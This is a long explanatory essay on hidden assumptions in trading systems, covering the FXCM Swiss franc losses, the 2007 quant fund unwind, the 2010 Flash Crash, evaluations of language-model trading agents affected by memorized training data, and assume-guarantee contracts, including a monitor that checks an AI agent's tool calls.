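According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2016), the rate dropped to 1.1659 within seconds and triggered FXCM's "seatbelts", which halted trading or suppressed prices that looked abnormal. Customers could not see quotes or close their positions. FXCM took almost 45 minutes to reset the seatbelts, and by then the rate had fallen as low as 1.0120. FXCM had assumed that a very unusual price is an error, as Interactive Brokers did with oil five years later.

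The trade outlet Finance Magnates reported that FXCM's customers held just over $1 billion in euro–franc positions against about $80 million of collateral, or roughly 8%. The table applies that ratio to a made-up customer who bought €100,000 at 1.2010 with a deposit of 9,608 francs and a stop-loss order at 1.1950.

| Exit price | Loss in francs | What remains of the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1950 (the stop) | 600 | 9,008 |
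| 1.1659 (seconds after the announcement) | 3,510 | 6,098 |
| 1.0120 (the low in the complaint) | 18,900 | −9,292 |

Selling at 1.1659 would have left this customer with money in the account. But with so few buyers, probably few customers could have sold at that price, even without the seatbelts.

FXCM bore its customers' losses because it had matched each customer's trade with an identical one at a bank, and it had to pay the banks even if the customers could not pay. It had also advertised that it would not pursue customers for negative balances. FXCM (2015) announced that day that customers owed it about $225 million. According to the CFTC complaint, the firm was at least $200 million short of a capital requirement of about $25 million, so its debts exceeded its assets by about $175 million. The next day it borrowed about $279 million on poor terms. A court later fined it $650,000 (FX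 Markets, *Court fines FXCM over SNB undercapitalisation*).

FXCM's chief executive told Euromoney that he believed the system had operated properly. Apart from the seatbelts, the software did do what its designers had written it to do. But it could protect the firm only while prices moved in small steps. He had once stated that assumption himself, saying "Currencies don't move that much", as quoted in InvestmentNews' *U.S. retail foreign-exchange brokers cracking under Swiss shock*.

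Like FXCM, Interactive Brokers was hit by customer losses, which Gandel (2015) put at $120 million in *Individual investors lose more than $400 million on bad Swiss currency bets*.

### Language-model traders in rising and falling markets

An analyst can look up which 500 or 1,000 days went into a volatility estimate. But a language model's assumptions about markets come from all its training text, up to a date called the training cutoff, and nobody outside the developer can list that text. Researchers therefore judge language-model traders mainly by their results.

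The impressive early results came from short periods. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that most evaluations cover six to twelve months of a single market regime. The agent system TradingAgents, for example, reported Sharpe ratios of 5.6 to 8.2 from three months of a rising market. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above a risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of returns. Holding a typical large US stock over two decades gives a ratio of about 0.3.

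In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built FINSABER, a framework for testing whether such results last. They tested two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, which use a language model to decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a stock. They first repeated FinMem's original test, which covered October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem's developers had reported a 61.8% gain on Tesla. The rerun gained 19.9% with GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% with the larger GPT-4o. Both still beat holding the stock, which lost 20.5%, but the original result is fragile, since the gain shrank so much when others repeated the test.

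They then ran both agents over 2004 to 2024, on stocks drawn from the S&P 500 as it stood at the time, including companies that later disappeared from the market. On randomly chosen stocks, buying and holding had a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, against 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. The agents beat buying and holding on some measures. When a momentum rule picked the stocks, FinAgent returned 14.0% a year, against 9.9% for holding them, but its Sharpe ratio was lower.

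Li, Kim and colleagues also sorted the years by regime and averaged the Sharpe ratios:

| Strategy | Years when the index rose 20% or more | Years when it fell 20% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

They conclude that the agents are too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. The first claim is better supported than the second, because the twenty years of test data contain only one example of the regime that matters most for losses. The S&P 500 fell by at least 20% in only one of those calendar years, 2008, and just missed that mark in 2022.

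A later study partly disagrees about falling markets. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested six models in 2020, 2022 and 2026. The title refers to a standard equation that splits an agent's return R into a part due to the market's return R_m and a remainder:

R − R_f = α + β(R_m − R_f) + ε

R_f is the risk-free rate and ε is noise. Beta (β) measures exposure to the market, and alpha (α) is the return that this exposure does not explain, which people often take as a sign of skill. In 2022 the six models lost less than the market only because they held less stock. None of them earned a statistically significant alpha, and neither did FinMem or FinAgent. Newer models may be more careful in a downturn, but they could have held more cash without forecasting one.

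### When the model already knows the answers

Most of these tests cover periods described in the language model's training data. A 2023 model was trained on text about the markets of 2021, so a test on 2021 may measure what it memorized. A volatility formula cannot have this flaw because it isn't trained on text.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with five agents, all running on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. It compared two six-month periods in which the market rose by almost the same amount, 13.8% in the middle of 2021 and 13.4% in late 2024. After the cutoff, the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower and their Sharpe ratios 51% to 62% lower. The two periods may have differed in other ways, so this comparison alone cannot establish leakage.

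A direct test of memory is more convincing. The same researchers put 2,000 questions about 2022 and early 2023 to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3, such as Nvidia's closing price on March 15, 2022. An answer within 1% earned full marks. The models averaged 85% on prices and 93% on how stocks had reacted to events. The researchers also trained two small models on 2020–2022 market data. These models became much more accurate on dates inside that period (one went from 52% to 72%) but about a fifth less accurate on data they had not seen.

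They also gave the agents false inputs, such as deleted news or random prices, and found that 69% to 82% of predictions stayed the same. They interpret this as recitation from memory, but it could also mean that the agents tend to recommend buying regardless of the input. Their remedy, which has the language model write trading code instead of making each decision, cut the share of unchanged predictions to between 24% and 34%. But the method selects code partly for a low score on this same measure, so the improvement is weak evidence that the leakage is gone.

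Other research supports the main finding. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which models recalled exact index levels from before their training cutoff and none from after it. In another study, forecasts were better for companies and dates the model had probably seen in training, and this advantage vanished after the cutoff. According to the survey, telling a model to ignore what it knows did not help, but using models trained only on older text did. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) concludes that the models' only edge in trading around earnings reports and bad news was memorized in training.

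Leakage does not show that the agents are worthless. Li, Zeng and colleagues write that almost every published agent fails to beat a random baseline after the cutoff, but several agents in their results for July 2024 to June 2025 beat buying and holding. TradingAgents, for example, made 59% on Nvidia, while the stock rose 28%. It is also unclear how leakage fits with FINSABER, where agents that may have known the future still lost to the market. This is probably because models remember famous companies in recent years much better than a random stock in 2006.

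Tests on data from after the models' training cutoff avoid the problem. *StockBench* (2025) tested agents on large US stocks from March to July 2025, and most did not beat a buy-and-hold strategy. *AI-Trader* (2025) had six models trade US stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies live, and found mostly poor returns and weak risk management. General ability did not help much, since *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that the strongest models on general benchmarks were not the best traders.

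Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report better results in *Inside the Trading Loop*, where a simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, against 14.4% for a fund tracking the S&P 500. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules, so its gains are not evidence about the language model. Its largest fall from a peak was also bigger than the fund's.

All the clean tests are short because they can cover only the period between the model's cutoff and today, and a newer model usually replaces the tested one within months. That period has included only one or two regimes. Starting a test earlier would cover more regimes, but the model may remember them. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) adds that nobody can repeat a live test, and that the same model may trade very differently from one run to the next.

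*From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by hiding information that would let a model recognize the period. It compares ten leading models on Chinese stocks over 548 trading days up to April 2026, and runs one model through ten shorter windows, ranging from a steady decline to a 24% surge. Only one window falls entirely after that model's cutoff, so the results from the other nine rest on the assumption that the model cannot work out the date from the remaining information.

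### Would longer samples solve the problem?

Using more data often helps. FINSABER's 20 years of data exposed weaknesses that six months had concealed, and the 1,000-day estimate for the franc was less wrong than the 500-day one, in both cases because the extra data included a different regime. More data from the same regime only makes the estimate more precise, as with the toy program's 1,000 quiet days. Another ten years under the floor would have lowered the franc's estimated volatility further.

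The Swiss National Bank had never set a floor against the euro before 2011, so even the full history of the euro–franc rate before January 2015 could not have shown what happens when the bank abandons one.

Adding the missing event can also make the next forecast worse. Once the 15.55% move was in the data, the EWMA model's VaR for January 19 rose to €89, 56 times its forecast for the day of the break. Danielsson argues that such figures greatly overstated the risk. The franc had jumped because the floor had held it away from its market value, and that gap had closed. A margin system using the new number would have required huge deposits to cover a risk that had passed.

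He adds that the jump is evidence about other currencies that a central bank still holds at a fixed rate. An analyst in 2014 could have learned more from a few failed currency pegs elsewhere than from another thousand days of franc prices. But statistical tests on the franc's own prices would not have led the analyst to that comparison. The analyst would first have had to recognize that the low volatility depended on the SNB.

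## Assumptions about other traders: 2007, 2010 and 2026

Most trading programs depend on buyers and sellers whom nobody can identify in advance, unlike the franc, which held steady because of one buyer that everyone could name. A program that sells shares assumes that someone will buy them at close to the current price, and traders call a market liquid when that is usually true. Its designers also assume, often without thinking about it, that not too many other people own the same shares or follow the same rule. When too many do, traders call the position crowded. A crowded position is hard to sell because the people who would normally buy more are trying to sell too.

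### The losses of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds suddenly lost large sums, at first while the rest of the stock market was calm. These "quantitative market-neutral" funds used computers to pick hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to sell short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The two sides were equal in value, so a general rise or fall in the market should have had little effect. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports of losses between 5% and 30% for the month to date. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", a number that, as with the franc, mostly measures how wrong the model was.

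Funds keep their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo built a simple stand-in and ran it on the recorded prices of about 3,700 US stocks. Each day it buys the previous day's losers and shorts the previous day's winners:

ωᵢ,ₜ = −(1/N) × (Rᵢ,ₜ₋₁ − Rₘ,ₜ₋₁)

Here ωᵢ,ₜ is the amount of stock i to hold on day t, Rᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is its return the day before, and Rₘ,ₜ₋₁ is the average return of all N stocks that day. If the average return was 1% and one stock fell 2%, that stock lagged the average by three points, so the strategy buys three times as much of it as of a stock that lagged by one point. The amounts add up to zero, so purchases and short sales balance.

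Like the toy program, this "contrarian" strategy makes money if prices bounce back. It also helps traders who are in a hurry to sell, because it buys from them when their selling pushes a price down. It loses money when the selling goes on for days, so its losses are a good indicator of large liquidations.

| 2007 | Basic strategy | With 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, August 6 | +0.50% | +2.0% |
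| Tuesday, August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday, August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday, August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday, August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Whole week | −0.43% | −1.72% |

The basic strategy lost 6.85% from Tuesday to Thursday, or 7.6 standard deviations based on 2006 data. Leverage made the loss much worse. Khandani and Lo measure leverage as purchases plus short sales, divided by the fund's own capital. The basic strategy has $100 of each for every $100 of capital, so its leverage is 2:1. At 8:1, every gain and loss is four times as large.

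They inferred the 8:1 ratio from the strategy's shrinking profits, not from any fund's books. Before trading costs, its average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, as more money went into similar strategies. To match its 1998 return, a fund would have needed leverage of about 7.8:1 by 2006. Competition therefore gave managers a reason to borrow more as the trade became more crowded.

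### How one fund's sales became every fund's losses

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large market-neutral fund quickly closed its positions, perhaps to cover losses on subprime mortgages. Its selling lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned. When it bought back the shares it had shorted, it raised the prices of shares those funds had also shorted. The other funds lost money on both and had to reduce their positions too.

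A made-up fund shows why. It has $100 million of capital and 8:1 leverage, so it owns $400 million of shares and is short another $400 million. It loses 16% of its capital over Tuesday and Wednesday, about what the simulated strategy lost. It now has $84 million of capital, but its positions still total about $800 million, so its leverage is now 9.5:1. To get back to 8:1, it has to sell about $64 million of shares and buy back about $64 million of its short positions. These trades are prudent for one fund, but they add to the losses of every other fund with the same positions, which then has to do the same.

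This process hardly depends on how good the strategy is. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy that buys every stock with an odd identification number and shorts every stock with an even one. The strategy makes no economic sense, but if a big fund quickly closed its positions, everyone else using it would lose money.

Khandani and Lo's evidence is indirect but consistent. The S&P 500 rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday, so ordinary market news does not explain those losses. When they split the stocks into ten groups by company size, one of the middle groups lost 9.33% in three days, while the group of smallest companies gained about 2.5%. Large funds cannot trade much stock in tiny companies, and this kind of strategy made little profit on giant ones, so the losses were greatest where such funds probably held most. Prices also rebounded on Friday, which they probably would not have done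 if investors had learned something bad about the companies.

The rebound helped only funds that still held their positions. By the table's figures, a fund leveraged 8:1 that did nothing all week lost under 2%, while one that halved its positions on Thursday evening lost about 14%.

Still, one simple strategy cannot represent a whole industry. Khandani and Lo had no access to any fund's trading records and could not tell whether the first seller was forced to sell or chose to. They ask readers to be as skeptical of their hypotheses as they are.

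A follow-up paper, *What happened to the quants in August 2007? Evidence from factors and transactions data*, used records of individual trades and five common stock-picking rules. The evidence suggested that the selling had begun in July. The paper also identified two bursts of selling, one on the morning of August 1 and another from the market's opening on August 6 until 1 p.m. Market makers appear to have cut the money they put at risk from August 8. If so, the funds were wrong about liquidity as well as crowding that week.

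The follow-up also takes back Khandani and Lo's 2007 claim that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. They came to believe that even those directly involved may not have understood the wider situation. Goldman Sachs's asset management arm, whose Global Equity Opportunities Fund reportedly lost more than 30% in a week, wrote that there had been no obvious early warning. The analyst Matthew Rothman explained that the risk models had been too optimistic because they had not allowed for "quant managers/models becoming our own asset class, creating our own contagion".

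### May 6, 2010: a program that sold by volume

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, an event known as the Flash Crash. It affected 8,000 shares and funds, with falls of as much as 15%, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. In the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, CFTC and SEC staff centered their findings on one automated order.

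At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous about European debt, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (S&P 500 futures), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. It used an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small pieces. The algorithm was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the contracts traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

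Such a rule is reasonable because a big order stands out less in a busy market, and the program slows down when trading is thin. But the rule treats recent volume as a measure of how much other people are willing to buy. That assumption is its world model, and it is as implicit as the toy program's assumption about rebounds.

Volume is a poor measure of buying interest when buyers intend to sell again within seconds. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and try to keep only small holdings, were among the first to buy the contracts. They then resold them, often to each other, in what the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. Each resale counted as new volume, and the program sold faster as volume rose (finding summarized in CNNMoney, 2010).

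### How resales speed up the program

Suppose other people's normal business produces 10,000 trades a minute, one contract at a time. Lasting buyers, who intend to keep what they buy, will take up to 1,000 contracts a minute from the program near the current price. Let m be the number of times each contract the program sells changes hands within the minute, counting the program's own sale. If Vₜ is the volume in minute t and Sₜ is what the program sells, then

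Sₜ = 0.09 × Vₜ₋₁

Vₜ = 10,000 + m × Sₜ

Each contract goes straight to a buyer who keeps it when m = 1, but passes through other algorithms first when m is higher. The table gives the number of contracts the program sells each minute.

| Minute | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 4,055 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,606 | 5,280 |

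In the first column, the program never sells more than the lasting buyers will take. In the second, it exceeds their limit after a minute and levels off at about 1,640. In the third, it keeps speeding up because 12 × 0.09 is greater than 1, so each sale produces enough volume to trigger more than one further sale. The number of lasting buyers is the same in all three. The surplus contracts must go to traders who want to resell them quickly, or to new buyers who will buy only at a lower price.

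The real market was messier, since high-frequency traders do not resell every contract the same number of times, but the official report's figures show the same pattern. In one 14-second period at about 2:45 p.m., high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up owning only about 200 more. The program finished its sale in about 20 minutes. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using human traders and algorithms that took price and time into account.

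The E-mini stopped falling after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to come in. The sell program kept selling as prices recovered.

In remarks quoted on the blog of the brokerage Themis Trading, Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, compared the resales to a tennis rally that ends only when a buyer keeps the contract. He concluded that "high trading volume is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity". Volume can be an unreliable indicator outside crashes too. The finance professor Timothy Johnson studied US government bond trades from the 1990s and stock market data going back to 1927. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, his results contradict the common feeling that high volume and liquidity should go together.

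### Who caused the Flash Crash?

The official report did not name the seller, but the fund manager Waddell & Reed had already defended a sale of exactly this size. In a statement printed in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the firm said its 75,000 contracts were only about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day and that the market normally absorbs such orders easily. It said it was probably one of 250 firms trading E-minis during the sell-off. Euromoney also found people in the industry who did not believe one mutual fund's order had caused the crash.

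The comparison with total volume is the weak part of this defense because it relies on the same assumption as the program. *The Flash Crash*, an academic study of E-mini trading that day, sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. Sixteen high-frequency accounts made up almost 29% of the volume. The 1,263 accounts classed as fundamental buyers, which were building up lasting positions, made up 12%. The sale was therefore much larger relative to the traders who might keep the contracts than the 1% figure suggests.

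The researchers found that the high-frequency traders behaved on May 6 much as they had on the three days before, when there was no crash. They kept their holdings small and sold when they had bought too much. This habit was harmless in a calm market but made the fall worse when a large seller arrived. Pete Kyle, one of the researchers, thinks the feedback worked in both directions. He says in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the resales made the 9% program sell faster and so probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

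In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large E-mini sell orders that he intended to cancel, which made it look as if more people wanted to sell than really did. They said his orders had also contributed to the fall. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the next year, but his plea doesn't establish how much of the fall he caused.

The accounts are compatible, since a nervous market, false orders and a large sale could all have contributed to the crash. The case that the program's rule was flawed is stronger than the case that the program alone caused the crash, because without a price limit it would have kept selling into a falling market no matter who had started the fall.

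### The fund losses of autumn 2026

Market-neutral funds had another bad period in the autumn of 2026, when investors turned against companies connected with artificial intelligence. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* published preliminary figures from the research firm PivotalPath:

| Index | Return in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.87% |
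| All hedge funds | −1.25% |
| Multi-strategy funds | −1.69% |
| Equity market-neutral funds | −2.48% |

It was the market-neutral index's worst October on record and in the bottom tenth of its monthly returns over ten years. A strategy meant to be independent of the market had lost almost three times as much as the market. The S&P 500 fell only slightly, but there were much larger moves within it. PivotalPath's index of a few large technology companies fell 9%.

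Chinese quantitative funds did worse, according to Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026). The six strategies it lists that only buy shares all lost more than 10%, and market-neutral ones lost between 3% and 5%. Much of the loss at the first six came from the fall in Chinese shares. But all six also trailed the indexes they were trying to beat, by up to 4.4 percentage points, so their stock picking hurt them as well.

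The available November figures cover hedge funds of all kinds. They lost more than 3% on average in the week ending November 20, their worst week since April 2025, bringing the month's loss to 4%, according to JPMorgan data reported in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff* (2026).

Commentators blamed crowding. Institutional Investor says crowded AI positions "unwound", and Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026) names crowding as the cause in its headline. Neither article measures how much the funds' holdings overlapped.

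The evidence that funds were selling at the same time is better. Equity hedge funds cut their risk in the first week of November at the fastest pace in more than a decade, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade* (2026). Goldman Sachs, which analyzed 1,001 funds with positions worth $5.1 trillion, found that funds betting both for and against shares had cut their net exposure to about the level of April 2025. In May, PivotalPath had found that six of its hedge fund indexes were more closely correlated with world markets than ever before. But funds that own different shares can have correlated returns if those shares respond to the same news, so the correlation does not prove that one fund's sales caused another's losses.

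Some of the selling followed fixed rules. Volatility-control funds hold fewer shares when prices swing more. In a simple version,

share of the fund in stocks = target volatility / measured volatility

A fund with a 10% volatility target is fully invested when measured volatility is 10% and half invested when it reaches 20%. If sales make prices swing more, the fund has to sell more under this formula. Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility* (2026) reports that such funds had sold about $400 billion of shares since mid-October. It also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast, based on a model of how trend-following funds behave, that those funds would sell another $68 billion over five trading days. The formula shows that a selling spiral is possible, but neither figure shows how much of the price fall the funds caused.

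A repeat of 2007 would be hard to recognize in monthly figures. Khandani and Lo report that an index of market-neutral funds lost only 0.39% in August 2007, because the worst losses and the rebound fell in the same month. The evidence for forced selling that year came from daily returns, which showed heavy losses in a calm market followed by a sharp recovery. In October 2026, technology shares were falling too, so the funds could have lost money simply by owning the wrong companies. There was also a gap of 3.66 percentage points between the top and bottom market-neutral managers, and some large firms known for quantitative trading made money, including D. E. Shaw, whose Composite fund gained 0.7%. Crowding probably contributed to the losses, but it is impossible to tell how much without knowing what the funds held.

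In early December, the bank UBS still favored market-neutral funds, according to Hedgeweek's *AI selloff hits equity hedge funds as UBS favours market-neutral strategies* (2026).

### What a test on past prices leaves out

Recorded prices come from orders that other traders sent, without any from the program being tested. Testing the program on those prices therefore assumes that it can trade without affecting anyone.

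This is nearly true for one small program. Suppose each contract sold lowers the price of the toy program's commodity by one cent. The program buys at $95 and sells one contract at $100, so its sale costs it about a cent. Now suppose a thousand firms run the same program, with one contract each. When the price reaches $100, they all sell, and the price falls to $90 by the last sale. They receive about $95 on average, so the profit is gone. They would also have pushed the price up when they bought, so most of them probably lose money.

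Each of the thousand firms has a test showing a gain of $5 a contract. If they compared results, the agreement would only make them more confident.

A careful tester can estimate the effect of the firm's own orders and subtract it. The effect of imitators is much harder to estimate because they don't publish their holdings. The effect of each order also varies with market conditions. A sale that moves the price by one cent on a normal day may move it by ten when the usual buyers have withdrawn, as some seem to have done in August 2007.

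Past prices do reflect the trades of other funds that were using the same strategy. Khandani and Lo's study tested one strategy on recorded prices, and it revealed the losses of August 2007 because real funds had moved those prices by selling. But the same test in July 2007 would have been reassuring. The obvious crisis to check was August and September 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in a similar spiral of losses and forced sales, mainly in bonds. The simulated stock strategy was hardly affected in those months. Khandani and Lo suggest this was because less money was following such strategies in 1998, with less leverage, and fewer firms held both bond trades and stock portfolios of this kind.

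The falling profits were a clue that the imitators had arrived. But a manager who understood this and cut leverage while competitors did not would earn lower returns than they did. Khandani and Lo point out that even if all managers agreed to borrow less, each would gain by breaking the agreement.

A tester can also run many copies of a program against each other in a simulated market, which at least shows that a stampede is possible. The severity of the simulated stampede depends on how many copies the tester includes, and in August 2007 no fund knew how many others were running similar strategies.

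## Contracts that state what a system needs from its environment

A designer who cannot find out how many other firms run the same strategy can still write down how many buyers the program needs. Engineers call the result a contract, which pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about how the system will behave while that assumption holds.

### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

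The idea comes from ordinary programming. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, explains it with the example of a courier in Paris. The customer must pay 100 francs and hand over a package that weighs at most 5 kilograms and measures at most 2 meters in any dimension. In return, the courier must deliver it within four hours. If the package weighs 8 kilograms, the courier doesn't have to deliver it.

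In a program, the two parties to a contract are a routine (a piece of code that does one job) and the code that calls it. A precondition states what must be true when the routine starts, and a postcondition states what will be true when it finishes. An invariant is a condition that every routine in a group must preserve. For a brokerage account, one invariant might be that the shares held equal the shares bought minus the shares sold.

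Meyer treats a missing precondition as "Require True", which is always satisfied, so a routine without a precondition has to work in every situation. Under his No Hidden Clauses rule, a caller who meets the listed conditions is entitled to the result, and nobody can add conditions later. If the margin formula at Interactive Brokers had no precondition, by this standard it should have given the right deposit at any price. But Meyer exempts general rules, such as laws and common business practice, which are part of every contract of a given kind even if nobody writes them out. Until 2020, most oil traders would probably have considered positive prices one of these rules.

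For Meyer, a violated precondition is a bug in the calling code, and a violated postcondition is a bug in the routine. He also rejects checking a condition twice: either the caller ensures it or the routine handles it, but never both. This works when both parties are software, because a programmer can fix the caller. But a trading program's "caller" is partly a market, and a programmer can't bring back buyers who have left. Any check for buyers therefore has to be in the program or in something that monitors it.

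### How a correct program can fail its purpose

In "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson separate the machine that engineers build from its environment, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines as the part of the real world relevant to the project. A requirement R describes how people want the environment to be. A specification S describes what the machine does at the point where it meets the environment. The two are connected by domain knowledge K, facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does:

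K, S ⊢ R

The formula K, S ⊢ R means that K and S together prove R. Software engineers still learn this rule, which Godfrey, Berry and Trefler call the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula (*A reference model for requirements engineering*, 2023). Zave writes on her website that the environment is "the only thing" that matters for requirements.

The sell program of May 6, 2010 fits the formula well. Its specification was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's volume, and as far as anyone knows it did. The requirement was presumably to sell 75,000 contracts without pushing the price down much. To derive the requirement from the specification, K has to include the claim that high volume means many willing buyers. That claim was false that day, so the requirement failed even though the program met its specification and would have passed a test against it.

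### A contract for a selling program

Suppose a client asks a program to sell 6,000 shares, now trading at about $100, and never to accept less than $95 for any of them. The program sells 100 shares at a time. It reads the best bid, the highest price that any buyer currently offers. If this is at least $96, it sends a market order, with no price limit. Its designers write this contract:

- Assumption A: the bid is no more than one second old when the order arrives, and buyers then want at least 100 shares at prices within $1 of the best bid.
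- Guarantee G: every share sells for at least $95.

Benveniste and colleagues set out a mathematical theory of such contracts in *Contracts for System Design* (2018), and Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, summarize its definitions. A and G are sets of behaviors. In this example, a behavior is one complete history of prices, orders and sales. M is the set of all histories that the program can take part in. The program satisfies the contract C = (A, G) when

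A ∩ M ⊆ G

Whenever the program runs and the assumption holds, the guarantee holds too. An equivalent formula is M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of histories in which the assumption fails.

The program does not satisfy the contract. It would if the best bid stayed at $96, since 96 − 1 = 95, but the definition covers every history in A, including one in which the best bid drops from $96 to $93 within a second. In that history, the program's information is fresh by the contract's standard and the buyers are there, but some shares may sell for $92.

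The designers can repair this by adding a third condition to A (the best bid never falls by more than $1 in a second) and raising the program's threshold to $97. The lowest possible price is then 97 − 1 − 1 = $95. The check has exposed a condition that nobody had listed, and software can search for such conditions.

### When the assumption fails, or can never hold

If the price feed freezes at $100 while the market falls to $60, the program keeps selling, at $60 or less, without breaking its contract. Every history in which A is false belongs to ¬A and so satisfies the definition, whatever the program does. FXCM's chief executive was in a similar position in 2015 when he said that his firm's system had operated properly.

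*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on language-model agents, argues that this all-or-nothing rule suits them badly. It proposes contracts in which a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee proportionately. The selling program's guarantee can be weakened this way when prices arrive late. If the bid is t seconds old and the other conditions hold, no share sells for less than 97 − t − 1 dollars, which is $94 after two seconds and $86 after ten. But this calculation still assumes that the $1-a-second limit holds and that there are buyers. In the Swiss franc break, prices jumped, buyers vanished and FXCM's customers lost their quotes within about a minute, so one assumption could not make up for the failure of another.

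An assumption can also be too strong. If A contains a contradiction, it is the empty set, so every program satisfies the contract, including one that sells all 6,000 shares for a cent each. Xiao and colleagues call a contract compatible if A is not empty, which software can check. They call a contract consistent if some program could satisfy it, meaning that G ∪ ¬A is not empty.

The compatibility check only finds logical contradictions. Suppose a software vendor assumes that buyers always want a million shares within one cent of the best bid. This assumption is logically consistent, but it may never hold in a real market. The vendor has a reason to write such assumptions because, as Meyer notes, a stronger precondition makes the supplier's job easier and the client's harder. The client can check the assumption against past records. The guarantee is worthless if the assumption held on none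 of the last 250 trading days, and was useful if it held on all of them, at least in that regime.

### Refinement and composition

Refinement is the rule for replacing one contract with a better one. In the formulas below, each G stands for its full form, G ∪ ¬A, which does not change which programs satisfy the contract. A contract C′ = (A′, G′) refines C = (A, G) when

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G

The new contract C′ must cover every environment that the old contract C covered and guarantee at least as much. Any program that satisfies C′ then also satisfies C.

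The selling program could use limit orders at $95 instead of market orders. A limit order does not sell below its limit, so the price guarantee no longer depends on fresh prices, nearby buyers or slow price changes. It still depends on the exchange following the order's instructions, but the old guarantee also relied on that unwritten assumption. The new contract makes the same price guarantee under a weaker assumption, so it refines the old one. It would have protected the client from selling at $60 when the feed froze.

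The program still needs buyers, though. If the market falls to $60, the client keeps the unsold shares. Selling all 6,000 shares within the hour could be guaranteed only if there were buyers at $95 or more throughout. Neither version of the program gives that guarantee, and a client who reads only about the $95 floor may not notice.

Composition is the rule for combining components. The combined contract of two components is

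G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The combined system must meet both components' guarantees. Its assumption is the weakest one under which each component gets what it needs, given that the other keeps its guarantee. For example, suppose the price feed guarantees bids no more than a second old, provided its data line to the exchange works. When the designers connect the feed to the original selling program, the outside world no longer has to supply fresh bids. It must now supply a working data line, enough buyers and a best bid that falls slowly.

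No component can supply the last two, and running a second copy of the program increases the need for buyers. Each copy needs buyers for 100 shares within $1 of the best bid. If both sell at once and buyers want only 150 shares in that range, one copy uses up bids the other needs. Neither copy guarantees to leave any bids for the other, so the pair needs buyers for 200 shares. A bank that runs both copies can work this out from their contracts, but the funds of August 2007 could not, because the other copies belonged to competitors.

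### Temporal contracts for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts on the world through tool calls, which are requests to other programs to do things like send an email, issue a refund or place an order. Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent, which checks these calls against contracts written in temporal logic. This logic adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary true-or-false conditions. One contract forbids refunds until there has been an approval and caps each refund at $42. If the agent proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent blocks the call before any money moves.

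An assumption in ContrAgent can mention only things the environment decides, such as tool results, user messages and permissions. At each point in a session, a contract has one of three values. FAIL means the agent has permanently violated the guarantee and the assumption has not permanently failed. IDLE means the assumption has permanently failed. ACTIVE covers everything else, including a duty the agent can still carry out. The table applies these values to the original selling program, supposing that ContrAgent could observe everything in its contract.

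| What happens | Value of the contract |
|---|---|
| Every share sells for at least $95 | ACTIVE |
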